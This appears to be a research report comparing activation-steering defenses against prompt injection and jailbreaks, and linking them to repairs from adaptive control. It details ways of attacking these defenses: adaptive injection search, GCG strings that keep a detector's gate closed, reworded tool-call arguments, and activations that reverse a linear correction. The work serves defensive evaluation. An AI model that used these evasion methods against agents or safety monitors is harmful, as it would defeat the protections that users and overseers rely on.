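The test must also measure how much the defense reduces the model's usefulness. In one of Russinovich's tests, a simple filter that removes most of an agent's tools stopped every static attack, but the agent kept only 10.9% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks. Russinovich therefore doesn't count a low attack success rate as a success if the defended model has stopped acting.

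A short limit on answer length can also lower the measured success rate of attacks. Attacks on undefended gpt-oss-20b succeeded in 36.0% of 172 cases with a limit of 768 tokens per turn, and in 46.5% of the same cases with a limit of 4,096. The shorter limit cut the model off before it finished carrying out the attacker's instruction, and the scoring program counted this as a failed attack.

Finally, the developer needs test cases that weren't used to choose the defense's settings. On the development data, one variant of CounterSteer halved the success rate of one type of attack, from 12.6% to 6.3%. On new data, these attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against the variant but 4.2% against the original, and Russinovich kept the original.

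### How CounterSteer chooses its direction

CounterSteer applies the same correction to all text that a tool returns, so it has no gating measurement that an attacker could change to turn the correction off.

To find the vector, Russinovich compared episodes in which the model followed an instruction embedded in a tool's output with otherwise matching episodes in which it resisted. The difference-in-means vector between the two groups is a candidate. It then has to pass a causal test on new episodes, in which subtracting it makes the model follow injections less often and adding it makes the model follow them more often. (On Gemma-4-31B the second half of this test was impossible, because the undefended model already followed every injection.)

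The causal test matters because a direction that detects attacks well can still be useless for steering. One candidate separated attacks cleanly, but steering with it only lowered the attack success rate from 30.3% to 29.9%. The SaP paper reports the same problem with an accurate classifier. An input-dependent defense that chooses its direction by classification accuracy may therefore choose one that results from the model's decision but doesn't influence it.

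On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with static injections, CounterSteer lowered the attack success rate on all five models tested. The rates ranged from 10.0% to 48.9% without the defense and from 0.6% to 7.9% with it. The models kept 93% to 100% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks.

Steering hurts performance more when a model has to reason about the steered text. When Russinovich placed benchmark questions inside a tool's output, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on MMLU fell from 81.0% to 70.2%, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 67.2% to 52.0%. Its score on grade-school math didn't change. Random vectors of the same size lowered performance on ordinary agent tasks at least as much, so much of the loss seems to come from disturbing the activations at all.

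### CounterSteer under attack

*CounterSteer* reports tests with several kinds of attacker, all of whom control only the text that tools return. The table gives the main results on gpt-oss-20b.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | No defense | CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDojo, six rounds | Which attempts succeeded | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Search over wordings, to cause a new tool call | The model's outputs | Not tested | 3 of 18 |
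| Search over wordings, to change an argument | The model's outputs | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Optimized text, rebuilt vector | Model weights and the published recipe | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Optimized text, exact vector | Model weights and the deployed vector | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
| Replay of successful human attacks | No knowledge of CounterSteer | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |

AutoDojo, the automated attacker that defeated PIGuard, keeps a list of injections ranked by score. In each round, a language model reads the list, guesses what kind of defense is running, and writes a new injection, which AutoDojo then tests on the defended agent. The attacker isn't told which defense it faces, but its search still adapts to that defense because every score comes from these tests.

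On Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer reduced AutoDojo's success rate from 73.0% to 18.8%, almost the same reduction as on gpt-oss-20b. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 37.7% to 30.7%. Russinovich considers the undefended rate on that model too low to distinguish between defenses, but the result gives little reason to rely on CounterSteer there. No defense-aware tests were run on Gemma-4-31B or GLM-4.5-Air.

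Most of AutoDojo's remaining success on gpt-oss-20b came from the four injections it started with. The best of these succeeded 14.7% of the time before any rewriting, and six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 percentage points. More rounds might raise the rate further, but Russinovich didn't run them.

The remaining attacks succeeded most often on banking tasks, at 45.8%. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to act on a document, for example by paying a bill, and the successful attack added a false item to the bill. The false item contains no instruction, so a vector that suppresses instruction-following has nothing to suppress. Ma and colleagues independently found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the document determine what the agent does.

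### The attacker with the exact vector

An attacker who had CounterSteer's exact vector and strength succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. The attacker used GCG to optimize a string of text, with the defense running throughout. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from 1.1% to 13.0%.

The result suggests that CounterSteer doesn't depend on keeping its vector secret, but the attack may have been weak. On the undefended model, the same injections succeeded in 26 of 52 cases without the optimized strings and in 22 with them. This comparison isn't entirely fair to the attacker, who optimized the strings against the defended model, but the experiment doesn't show that the optimizer could find a strong attack. The attacker also had only one attempt per case and could add text but not reword the injection.

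The attack's weakness was clearer when Russinovich used the same method to change an argument in a tool call. GCG searched for text that would make the model write the altered call immediately, but in all 306 successful attacks of this type that Russinovich examined, the model had reasoned first. A second version let the model reason before making the call, but the optimization mostly failed to converge. Russinovich therefore doesn't count the failure of either version as evidence that the defense is robust.

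A more specific attack exploited the way CounterSteer restores each activation's original magnitude. This step makes the steering a rotation, and larger activations rotate less. Text that made the activations 25% larger would have the same effect as cutting the steering strength by a fifth. In one test, a cut of that size raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 59.6%. At an even lower strength, the rate was 92.3%, above the 80.8% without steering.

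In control terms, CounterSteer has a small gain margin in this test, meaning that a modest loss of strength makes it fail. The attack didn't work because the best of 14 ways of writing the text enlarged the relevant activations by only 0.6%. The defense therefore depends on prompts being unable to enlarge these activations much, which Russinovich tested but did not prove. The steep loss of protection also matters for input-dependent steering, because a rule that weakened CounterSteer on prompts that looked harmless could make a disguised attack more likely to succeed.

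Russinovich didn't test text optimized to have a small component along the steering vector, which would attack the defense more directly. The tests also didn't include people attacking the live system. The 2,052 replayed human attacks had succeeded against other models with other defenses, so their failure shows only that they don't transfer to CounterSteer.

### Why changed arguments get through

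CounterSteer works much better against attacks that try to cause a new tool call than against attacks that change an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the account number in a payment. The search in the table tried 24 wordings for each case and counted the case as broken if any worked. Individual wordings succeeded 0.7% of the time for new tool calls. For changed arguments, they succeeded 30.3% of the time, down from 70.8% without the defense. Some of the most successful wordings were bland corrections that claimed no authority.

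One explanation is that CounterSteer corrects the activations before the model has decided whether to adopt the attacker's argument. Russinovich trained linear probes to predict this decision. On the injected text, they scored 0.527 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the point where the model wrote the argument, they scored between 0.82 and 0.90. In between, the model typically quoted the injected sentence in its own reasoning and later adopted it. The attack thus works through text the model wrote itself, which CounterSteer doesn't steer.

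Steering at the later point helped little. With a vector fitted there and applied to every generated token, attacks on a separate set of cases succeeded 4 times out of 65, compared with 5 without it. The search over wordings broke 11 of 18 cases, down from 13. A reading that predicts a decision well may come too late to change it, or the direction that predicts the decision may not control it.

Other defenses that work at run time did no better in the same search. The attacker broke 17 of 18 cases against CachePrune, which removes parts of the model's stored record of the text, and all 18 against Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt. Only SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model, did much better. The attacker broke 1 of 18 cases against it, but its training data included the same kinds of wording that the search used.

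### AGRI, a gated rival

AGRI (Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention) also defends agents against prompt injection, but it decides at each turn whether to act. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect from the activations whether the latest tool output contained an injection. If the probe's score is above 0.5, AGRI inserts a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning on that turn and the next three. Like an input-dependent steering defense, AGRI has a sensor and a gate, but it corrects the model with text instead of a vector.

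In static tests, the gate made AGRI more useful without making it less safe. On Qwen3-8B, attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time without a defense, 3.6% with the warning on every turn, and 2.9% with the gate. The model completed 54.3% of ordinary tasks with the constant warning and 69.1% with the gate. The gate improved performance on ordinary tasks in all six models tested.

The probe also kept working on two kinds of attack that were new to it. In one, a language model rewrote injections until they took over the agent. In the other, the injected text included an instruction to the model not to represent the attack in its activations. The probe scored at least 0.956 on both models tested, where 0.5 is chance. But neither attack used the probe's score to choose its text, so these results don't show how well the gate resists an attacker who tries to keep it closed.

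Russinovich rebuilt AGRI from its published description and ran AutoDojo against it. On gpt-oss-20b, 14.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.5% for CounterSteer. But AGRI kept only 78.0% of the model's usefulness on ordinary tasks, while CounterSteer kept 90.6% in the run used for this comparison. AGRI also made the model process about ten times as much text. On Qwen3-30B, AGRI did not measurably reduce usefulness on ordinary tasks, but 41.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 18.8% for CounterSteer. AGRI was a competing baseline here, so its developers might have got better results.

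These attacks often succeeded even when the probe detected the injection, the gate opened, and AGRI inserted the warning. Dong and colleagues had similarly found that undefended models obeyed injections that were detectable from their activations. AGRI's weakness on Qwen3-30B is therefore at least partly in its correction, and a better gate would not have stopped the attacks that succeeded this way.

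### When the gate is the weak point

JBShield, a jailbreak defense, failed against attackers who knew how it worked. It computes two scores from the model's activations, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds, so an attacker needs to lower only one of them.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, modified GCG to search for text that both suppresses the model's refusal and lowers JBShield's harmful-content score. On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against the detector alone and up to 30.7% against the full defense, which adds a mitigation step. The harmful-content score fell below its threshold while the jailbreak score stayed high. Recalibrating JBShield with more examples didn't stop the attack.

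JBShield had already reported a defense-aware test on the same model, using a different modification of GCG, in which no attacks succeeded. The difference between this result and Derya and Sunar's shows how much the outcome of a defense-aware test depends on the attacker's method.

AGRI and JBShield were tested against different attackers, which probably explains much of the contrast. AutoDojo, used against AGRI, gets feedback only on which injections succeed, so it doesn't specifically target the gate. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield included the gate's score in the quantity it minimized. JBShield's results fit the prediction that successful attacks on gated defenses will mostly leave the gate closed, but AGRI's results count against it for attackers who can't see the gate's score.

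Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, applies the point about undetectable attacks to gates. A gate that opens only when one layer's activation is far enough from a harmless reference can't respond to an attack that stays close to that reference, even if the gate checks again at every token. (Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code and withdrew support for the paper's experimental results, but the argument doesn't rely on them.) It is still unclear how easily prompts can produce such activations, though an optimized string of text did so against JBShield. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, had already found that attackers could evade many kinds of activation-based detector and still obtain harmful answers.

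Derya and Sunar propose a detector that is harder to evade. It takes 15 measurements of how closely the activations align with the refusal direction, across several layers and token positions, and flags combinations that are unusual for both harmless and ordinary harmful prompts. When they attacked it with full knowledge of its design, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

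This supports the idea that comparing readings across layers restricts an attacker, although the same researchers designed both the detector and the attack. The number of readings alone can't explain the improvement, because attackers had already beaten detectors that read thousands of activation entries. Derya and Sunar suggest that the attacker faces conflicting requirements, because the text has to suppress the refusal signal to jailbreak the model but keep that signal looking normal everywhere the detector reads it.

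### Static and defense-aware results side by side

The table compares defenses that steer activations or use them to trigger a correction. All figures are attack success rates in percent. The last column gives the defense-aware attack method's success rate on the undefended model, where the papers report it.

| Defense | Model | Static attacks | Defense-aware attack | Same method, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
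| ASTRA | Qwen2-VL | 6.1 | 58.2 | Not given |
| ASTRA | MiniGPT-4 | 9.1 | 13.6 | Not given |
| BarrierSteer | Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| BarrierSteer | Llama2-7B | 1.3 | 1.6 | 72.0 |
| JBShield, full defense | Llama-3-8B | 0 (developers' own defense-aware test) | Up to 30.7 | Not given |
| AGRI, rebuilt | gpt-oss-20b | 6.2 | 14.3 | 67.3 |
| AGRI, rebuilt | Qwen3-30B | 10.0 | 41.1 | 73.0 |
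| CounterSteer | gpt-oss-20b | 7.9 | 17.5 | 67.3 |
| CounterSteer | Qwen3-30B | 7.2 | 18.8 | 73.0 |
| CounterSteer | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0 | 30.7 | 37.7 |

The static rates are all 10% or lower, while the defense-aware rates range from 1.6% to 58.2%. As BarrierSteer's results already showed, a good static score doesn't predict which defenses will resist attackers who know how they work.

Results for the same defense vary widely between models. ASTRA, BarrierSteer and AGRI each did well on one model and badly on another, so a good result on one model doesn't show that a defense works in general. CounterSteer was consistent on two models and much less effective on the third, even though Russinovich fitted a separate vector to each.

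The table doesn't establish whether a fixed vector is safer than an input-dependent correction, because the attacks differed. ASTRA's attacker knew everything about the defense and could adjust an image pixel by pixel, which is easier to optimize than text. AutoDojo had only six rounds and received only its successes as feedback. For CounterSteer and AGRI, the static and defense-aware columns also come from different sets of cases, so part of the increase reflects harder cases rather than the attacker's rewriting. CounterSteer and AGRI are the fairest comparison because both faced the same attacker on the same models. The gated defense was slightly safer on one model and much less safe on the other.

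Stronger attackers than AutoDojo exist. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time on undefended models. Training the models to resist them helped in most cases, but left one small Gemma 4 model vulnerable. Russinovich didn't test CounterSteer against a trained attacker.

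AdaSteer isn't in the table because Zhao and colleagues tested it only against static attacks. An attacker who can edit activations while the model runs can do more than one who can only write prompts, and could try to cancel corrections like AdaSteer's directly. Chen, Dong and Xie (2026) used this kind of access to raise the average harmfulness score of models hardened against jailbreaks from 6% to 70% (*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*).

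## Repairs from robust adaptive control

Even a small lasting error can make an adaptive controller's parameters grow until the loop fails. Since the early 1980s, control engineers have dealt with this by changing the update law. *Robust Adaptive Control* (1996), a textbook by Ioannou and Sun, gives these repairs a chapter of their own. In its simplest form, the unrepaired law is

dθ/dt = γ·w·e

Here θ is the parameter, e is the error, w is the signal that θ multiplies, and γ is the adaptation speed. If γ and w are 1 and the error stays at 0.1, θ grows by 0.1 every second without limit.

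### Dead zone

A dead zone stops the update while the error is small:

dθ/dt = γ·w·e if |e| > η, and 0 otherwise

Sanei and French, in *Projections or Dead-Zones*, analyze a controller with a single gain θ, where u = −θ·y, y is the output and dθ/dt = y². Suppose the plant is dy/dt = y + u + d, with a constant disturbance d of 0.1. The output stays near 0.1/(θ − 1), which is never zero, so θ keeps rising. It passes 4 after about 15 minutes and 10 after about seven hours. With a dead zone of 0.1, θ stops rising once the output stays below 0.1, which requires θ to be at least 2.

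The dead zone can leave a permanent error, because the output can stay anywhere inside the zone even after the disturbance has gone. To choose η, the designer also has to know how large the disturbance can be. An attacker who knew η could keep every error just below it, and the controller would never respond.

Thresholds are steering's closest counterpart to the dead zone. Activation capping makes no correction above its limit, and CAST makes none while its gate is closed. The evidence for thresholds is good on harmless prompts, where CAST's gate prevented most needless refusals in its developers' tests. But a classical dead zone switches off learning, whereas these thresholds switch off only the correction. Test-Time Immunization is closer to a dead zone because it trains its model only when its classifier flags a jailbreak.

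### Leakage

Leakage, also called sigma-modification, constantly pulls the parameter back toward a default, here zero:

dθ/dt = γ·w·e − σ·θ

Under a constant error, θ stops growing when the two terms balance, at

θ = γ·w·e/σ

With γ = w = 1, an error of 0.1 and σ = 0.05, θ settles at 2. If the error is three times as large, θ settles at 6.

But suppose the controller needs θ = 2 to remove the error. Leakage pulls θ back down as the error shrinks, so θ can stay at 2 only if an error of 0.1 remains. Leakage therefore causes a steady-state error even without a disturbance.

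Leakage also makes the controller lose what it has learned. Once the error is gone, θ loses 63% of its value every 1/σ seconds, or 20 seconds in this example. *The Issue of Transients in Leakage-based Model Reference Adaptive Control* (Tao, Roy and Baldi, 2020) describes how, in plants that switch between modes, the gains for an inactive mode decay toward zero, so the controller has to relearn them at every switch. A jailbreak defense with leakage would similarly lose its protection against an attack that had not appeared for a while.

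*Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2011) lists two variants that reduce these drawbacks. One multiplies the leakage by the size of the error, so it shrinks with the error. The other applies leakage only when the parameter exceeds a known bound.

Leakage could stop the drift of a moving threshold. In an earlier example, a biased classifier lowered the threshold τ by an average of 0.01η per prompt until the gate opened on every prompt. If the update rule also subtracts σ·(τ − τ₀), where τ₀ is the default, the threshold settles 0.01η/σ below the default. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the gap is only 0.1.

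No published paper on steering defenses appears to have tested leakage. The closest method is in Test-Time Immunization (Yu et al.), which mixes ordinary questions and answers into the training data to keep the model from becoming too defensive. This pulls the model's behavior toward normal but doesn't pull its parameters toward fixed values, as leakage would.

### Projection

Projection keeps the parameter inside a fixed range. It applies the usual update unless the parameter is at a limit and the update would push it further out, in which case the parameter stays at the limit. Matsutani and colleagues use a smooth version that gradually slows outward movement to zero within a thin layer at the edge of the range.

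Projection requires the designer to know a range that contains a good parameter value, and the parameter can still drift within that range. Sanei and French note that an arbitrarily small disturbance can prevent the output from converging to zero. They also compare projection with a dead zone, using a worst-case cost based on the peak values of the state, the control input and the control input's rate of change. If the projection limit is loose enough, the dead zone has the lower cost, because the projected controller behaves like the unrepaired one until the parameter reaches the limit. They report that projection has the lower cost under other conditions.

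Among steering defenses that learn, only Luan and colleagues' method for coding agents has a comparable limit, because it must choose from a fixed list of steering policies. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends that, when models learn in deployment, developers update as little of the model as the expected change requires and avoid large, lasting updates when feedback is poor or the system can't easily recover.

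Fixed rules can limit the correction. AdaSteer, for example, clips its steering strengths. BarrierSteer sets no such limit, and its strongest settings made one model much less useful.

### What bounded parameters can prove

Leakage and projection both keep parameters bounded under a bounded disturbance, but unmodeled dynamics are harder to handle because the disturbance they cause grows with the control input. The designer therefore can't assume in advance the bound that the standard proof for leakage needs. Projection keeps the parameter in its range regardless of the error, so Matsutani and colleagues can treat the loop as a linear system whose coefficients vary within known limits.

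They prove that every signal stays bounded, from any starting state of the plant, if

4·β_m·β_η·θ_max·λ_max < 1

Here θ_max is the limit on the feedback parameters and λ_max is the largest possible value of the plant's unknown input gain. The constant β_m is smaller when the reference model settles faster. The constant β_η is larger when the control input drives the unmodeled dynamics more strongly, and smaller when those dynamics die out faster.

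In one dimension, with a reference model that decays at a rate of 1 and input gains of 1, the condition is r·θ_max < 1, where r is the fraction of a steady control input that the unmodeled dynamics add to it and θ_max is the parameter limit. With a limit of 5, the condition holds if the unmodeled dynamics add less than 20%, and with a limit of 10, less than 10%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates it may still be stable.

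The proof assumes a linear plant with constant coefficients, full measurement of its state, and an ideal parameter inside the allowed range. A delay between the controller and the plant makes the result much weaker, because the condition then essentially requires the plant to be stable without control. For a language model, the result suggests keeping a learned steering strength within a narrow range, but it can't be used to calculate how narrow that range should be.

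### Normalization

Normalization divides the update by a measure of the signal's size, for example

dθ/dt = γ·w·e/(1 + w²)

Normalization matters most when a controller updates in discrete steps. Suppose the measured error e is w times the remaining parameter error. Each unnormalized step then multiplies the parameter error by 1 − γw². With a gain of γ = 0.1 and a signal of w = 1, the factor is 0.9 and the estimate improves. With w = 10, the factor is −9, so a single step reverses the error's sign and makes it nine times as large. Normalization brings the factor for w = 10 back to about 0.9.

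Normalization slows learning from large signals, and it doesn't stop drift, since a constant error still moves the parameter in one direction. Designers therefore combine it with other repairs. *Robust Direct Adaptive Controllers with a New Normalization Technique* (1994) adds a relative dead zone, whose width grows with the signals, and finds that the combination makes the loop more robust. A relative width suits unmodeled dynamics because the errors they cause also grow with the signals.

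Some steering methods, including CounterSteer, keep the activation's length constant, but this limits the activation, not a learning step. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation instead of adding a vector. The paper notes that the right strength for an added vector depends heavily on activation length at each layer. Many models also rescale activations before using them, which removes most changes in length.

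*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested whether an activation's length carries information about concepts. On seven models, probes given only the activation's direction did almost as well as probes given the full activation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance. The paper nevertheless concludes that steering shouldn't always keep the length fixed. None of this work tests whether keeping the length constant makes a feedback loop more stable.

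### Minimum waiting times

Switching between two stable settings can make a system unstable, as the example with settings A and B showed. Control engineers prevent this by holding each setting for a minimum time, called the dwell time.

Suppose that under any one setting, an error can first grow to at most 4 times its original size but then shrinks by 10% per token. After n tokens, it is at most 4 × 0.9ⁿ times its original size. This factor first drops below 1 at n = 14, so if the defense waits at least 14 tokens between switches, errors can't build up from one switch to the next.

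However, the defense may be using the wrong setting during those 14 tokens. A safety defense could switch to its stronger setting immediately and delay only the return to the weaker one. In this example, waiting 27 tokens before each return would be enough.

Some defenses already hold their settings for a long time. CAST decides once per answer, and AGRI, which inserts a warning into an agent's reasoning, keeps warning for three more turns. Their developers didn't test these choices as protection against instability.

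Another option is to avoid hard switching. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* trains a classifier at each layer to estimate the probability p that a token's activation needs steering, and blends the two versions:

h′ = (1 − p)·h + p·(steered h)

Because the response is gradual, two readings just on either side of p = 0.5 now get almost the same correction. If steering at earlier layers has already moved the activation to the safe side, p falls and later layers steer less. A steep enough slope can still cause overcorrection, so a gradual response doesn't guarantee stability.

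### Which repairs a fixed rule can use

Leakage, normalization of the update, and limits on a learned parameter matter only for defenses that update in deployment. They do not apply to AdaSteer and CAST, which do not update in deployment. Dead zones, limits on the correction, and waiting times can also help fixed rules, where they prevent side effects, overcorrection, or rapid switching rather than parameter drift.

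The repairs for learning could become more relevant to steering. *SPeaR* (2026) updates steering parameters during deployment while the network's weights stay frozen. It adapts image classifiers to new kinds of data, but a safety defense could use the same design.

Newer repairs require less prior knowledge. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, note that projection requires a bound on the unknown parameters and that a dead zone alone gives only local robustness. Of the standard changes to the update law, only leakage needs no parameter bound. Their controller is another version of DADS, the single-gain design that avoids drift without a known bound on the disturbance. It combines a dead zone with damping that strengthens as the gain and state grow, and brings the state to within a chosen small distance of the target.

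The designer must still know the sign of each input's effect, and the control input must be able to cancel the disturbances directly. Steering can fail both requirements, since a vector sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect and many disturbances lie in directions that steering can't reach.

### AlphaSteer and harmless prompts

AlphaSteer takes a different approach to limiting side effects, by making its correction insensitive to the directions in which harmless activations vary. Its rule is

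h′ = h + λ·D·P·h

P is a fixed matrix that removes the part of the activation h that lies in the harmless directions, keeping only the part in the null space of the harmless data. D is a learned matrix that turns what remains into a correction. If P removes all of a harmless activation, the correction is exactly zero at any strength λ.

To build P for a layer, the researchers collected activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and ranked directions by how strongly the activations extend along them. Few directions had a value of exactly zero, so they treated the weakest 60% as the null space. On LLaMA-3.1, this leaves about 2,460 of the 4,096 dimensions for detecting harmful prompts. They then fit D by least squares on 2,000 harmful prompts, with a penalty on large entries, so that D·P·h is close to a refusal vector r for each prompt.

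Suppose, for example, that activations have two entries, h₁ and h₂, and that h₂ is always 0 for harmless prompts. P then keeps only h₂. If h₂ is typically 2 for harmful prompts, the fitted correction is (h₂/2)·r, so a harmless prompt at (5, 0) gets no correction and a harmful one at (3, 2) gets the full r. The rule resembles a dead zone defined by the activation's direction instead of its size.

*AlphaSteer* reports tests against seven kinds of static jailbreak excluded from training. The table compares AlphaSteer with adding r to every prompt. All figures are percentages. The defense success averages are calculated from the individual attack scores, which don't match some of the paper's printed averages.

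| Model | Steering | Defense success | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | None | 49.4 | 92.4 | 81 |
| | r on every prompt | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 |
| | AlphaSteer | 92.7 | 91.2 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 |
| | r on every prompt | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.7 | 82.0 | 79 |
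| | r on every prompt | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.1 | 79.2 | 79 |

AlphaSteer removed nearly all of the damage while keeping nearly all of the protection. Unlike CAST's gate, it also had little effect on math problems. Accuracy on grade-school math fell by at most 4 points when the researchers removed all math from the harmless data.

How well harmless prompts are protected depends on the data used to compute P. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, LLaMA-3.1 answered only 58% of the harmless but alarming requests. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* argues that AlphaSteer's matrix can easily overfit a small dataset because its number of entries is the square of the activation's length, nearly 17 million per layer on LLaMA-3.1.

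Even with the full data, P doesn't remove all of a new harmless activation. On LLaMA-3.1, the harmless directions captured 95.9% to 99.3% of the squared length of new harmless activations. At 95.9%, what remains is a fifth as long as the original activation.

The size of the null space is therefore a compromise. Enlarging it from 60% to 99% of the directions raised average defense success on LLaMA-3.1 from 92.7% to 98.9%, but lowered grade-school math accuracy from 84% to 33%.

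Like CounterSteer, AlphaSteer can have a small gain margin. At its default strength of 0.5, it stopped 99% of attacks that used one version of FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing parts of its text. That rate fell to 49% at a strength of 0.45 and 2% at 0.4.

In the paper's one defense-aware test, GCG optimized its text for 200 steps with full access to the steered model. AlphaSteer stopped 95.5% of these attacks, compared with 79.5% when the model added r to every prompt and 57.5% with no defense. The static GCG results were similar (97% for AlphaSteer and 58% with no defense), so access to the defense gave the attacker little advantage. But unlike the successful attack on JBShield, this attack doesn't seem to have specifically targeted the defense's reading.

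The rule's structure suggests two such attacks. In the two-entry example, a disguised jailbreak at (3, 0.5) gets only a quarter of the correction. One at (3, −2) gets a correction of −r, which pushes the model away from refusing. Any linear rule can reverse the correction in this way, because reversing its input reverses its output. Whether prompts can produce such activations in a real model is an open question.

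*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2026) applies the same constraint to models that also read images. Against the strongest static image attacks on MiniGPT-4, its defense, NullSteer, lowered the attack success rate to 7.32%, compared with 9.09% for ASTRA, a difference of about two prompts out of 110. One term in the formula is meant to steer away from harmful directions, but as printed it pulls the correction toward them, probably because of a sign error.

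### Why the repairs can't fix the sensor

Suppose the thermostat's thermometer sits next to a radiator and reads 5 degrees too high. A dead zone would stop the controller from reacting to small fluctuations, leakage and projection would keep its parameters bounded, and normalization would keep its updates small. But the room would still be 5 degrees too cold, because every repair uses the same measured error as the original law. The proofs limit how the controller responds to a measurement, but they assume the measurement is right.

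One measurement in the *AlphaSteer* experiments was unreliable because it depended on which model judged the answers. When the undefended LLaMA-3.1 was tested on the Cipher attack, which hides requests in an encoding, GPT-4o counted every attack as a success and Llama-Guard-3-8B counted none. GPT-4o treated anything short of an explicit refusal as a jailbreak, while Llama Guard judged the visible content, which often looked harmless.

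A defense that retrained itself on GPT-4o's verdicts would learn from all of these attacks, while one that used Llama Guard's verdicts would learn from none. Projection would keep both defenses' parameters bounded, but at least one defense would still be learning from wrong labels.

Some researchers try to keep the sensor itself up to date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trains a jailbreak detector continuously and tests it on dated prompts, so that new attacks appear in roughly the order people shared them. *JailDAM* (2025), a detector for models that read images, updates a memory of concepts during use and adds a warning to any prompt it flags. Updating a sensor can correct outdated measurements, but its parameters can then drift and an attacker can influence them, so the sensor may need the same repairs as an adaptive controller.
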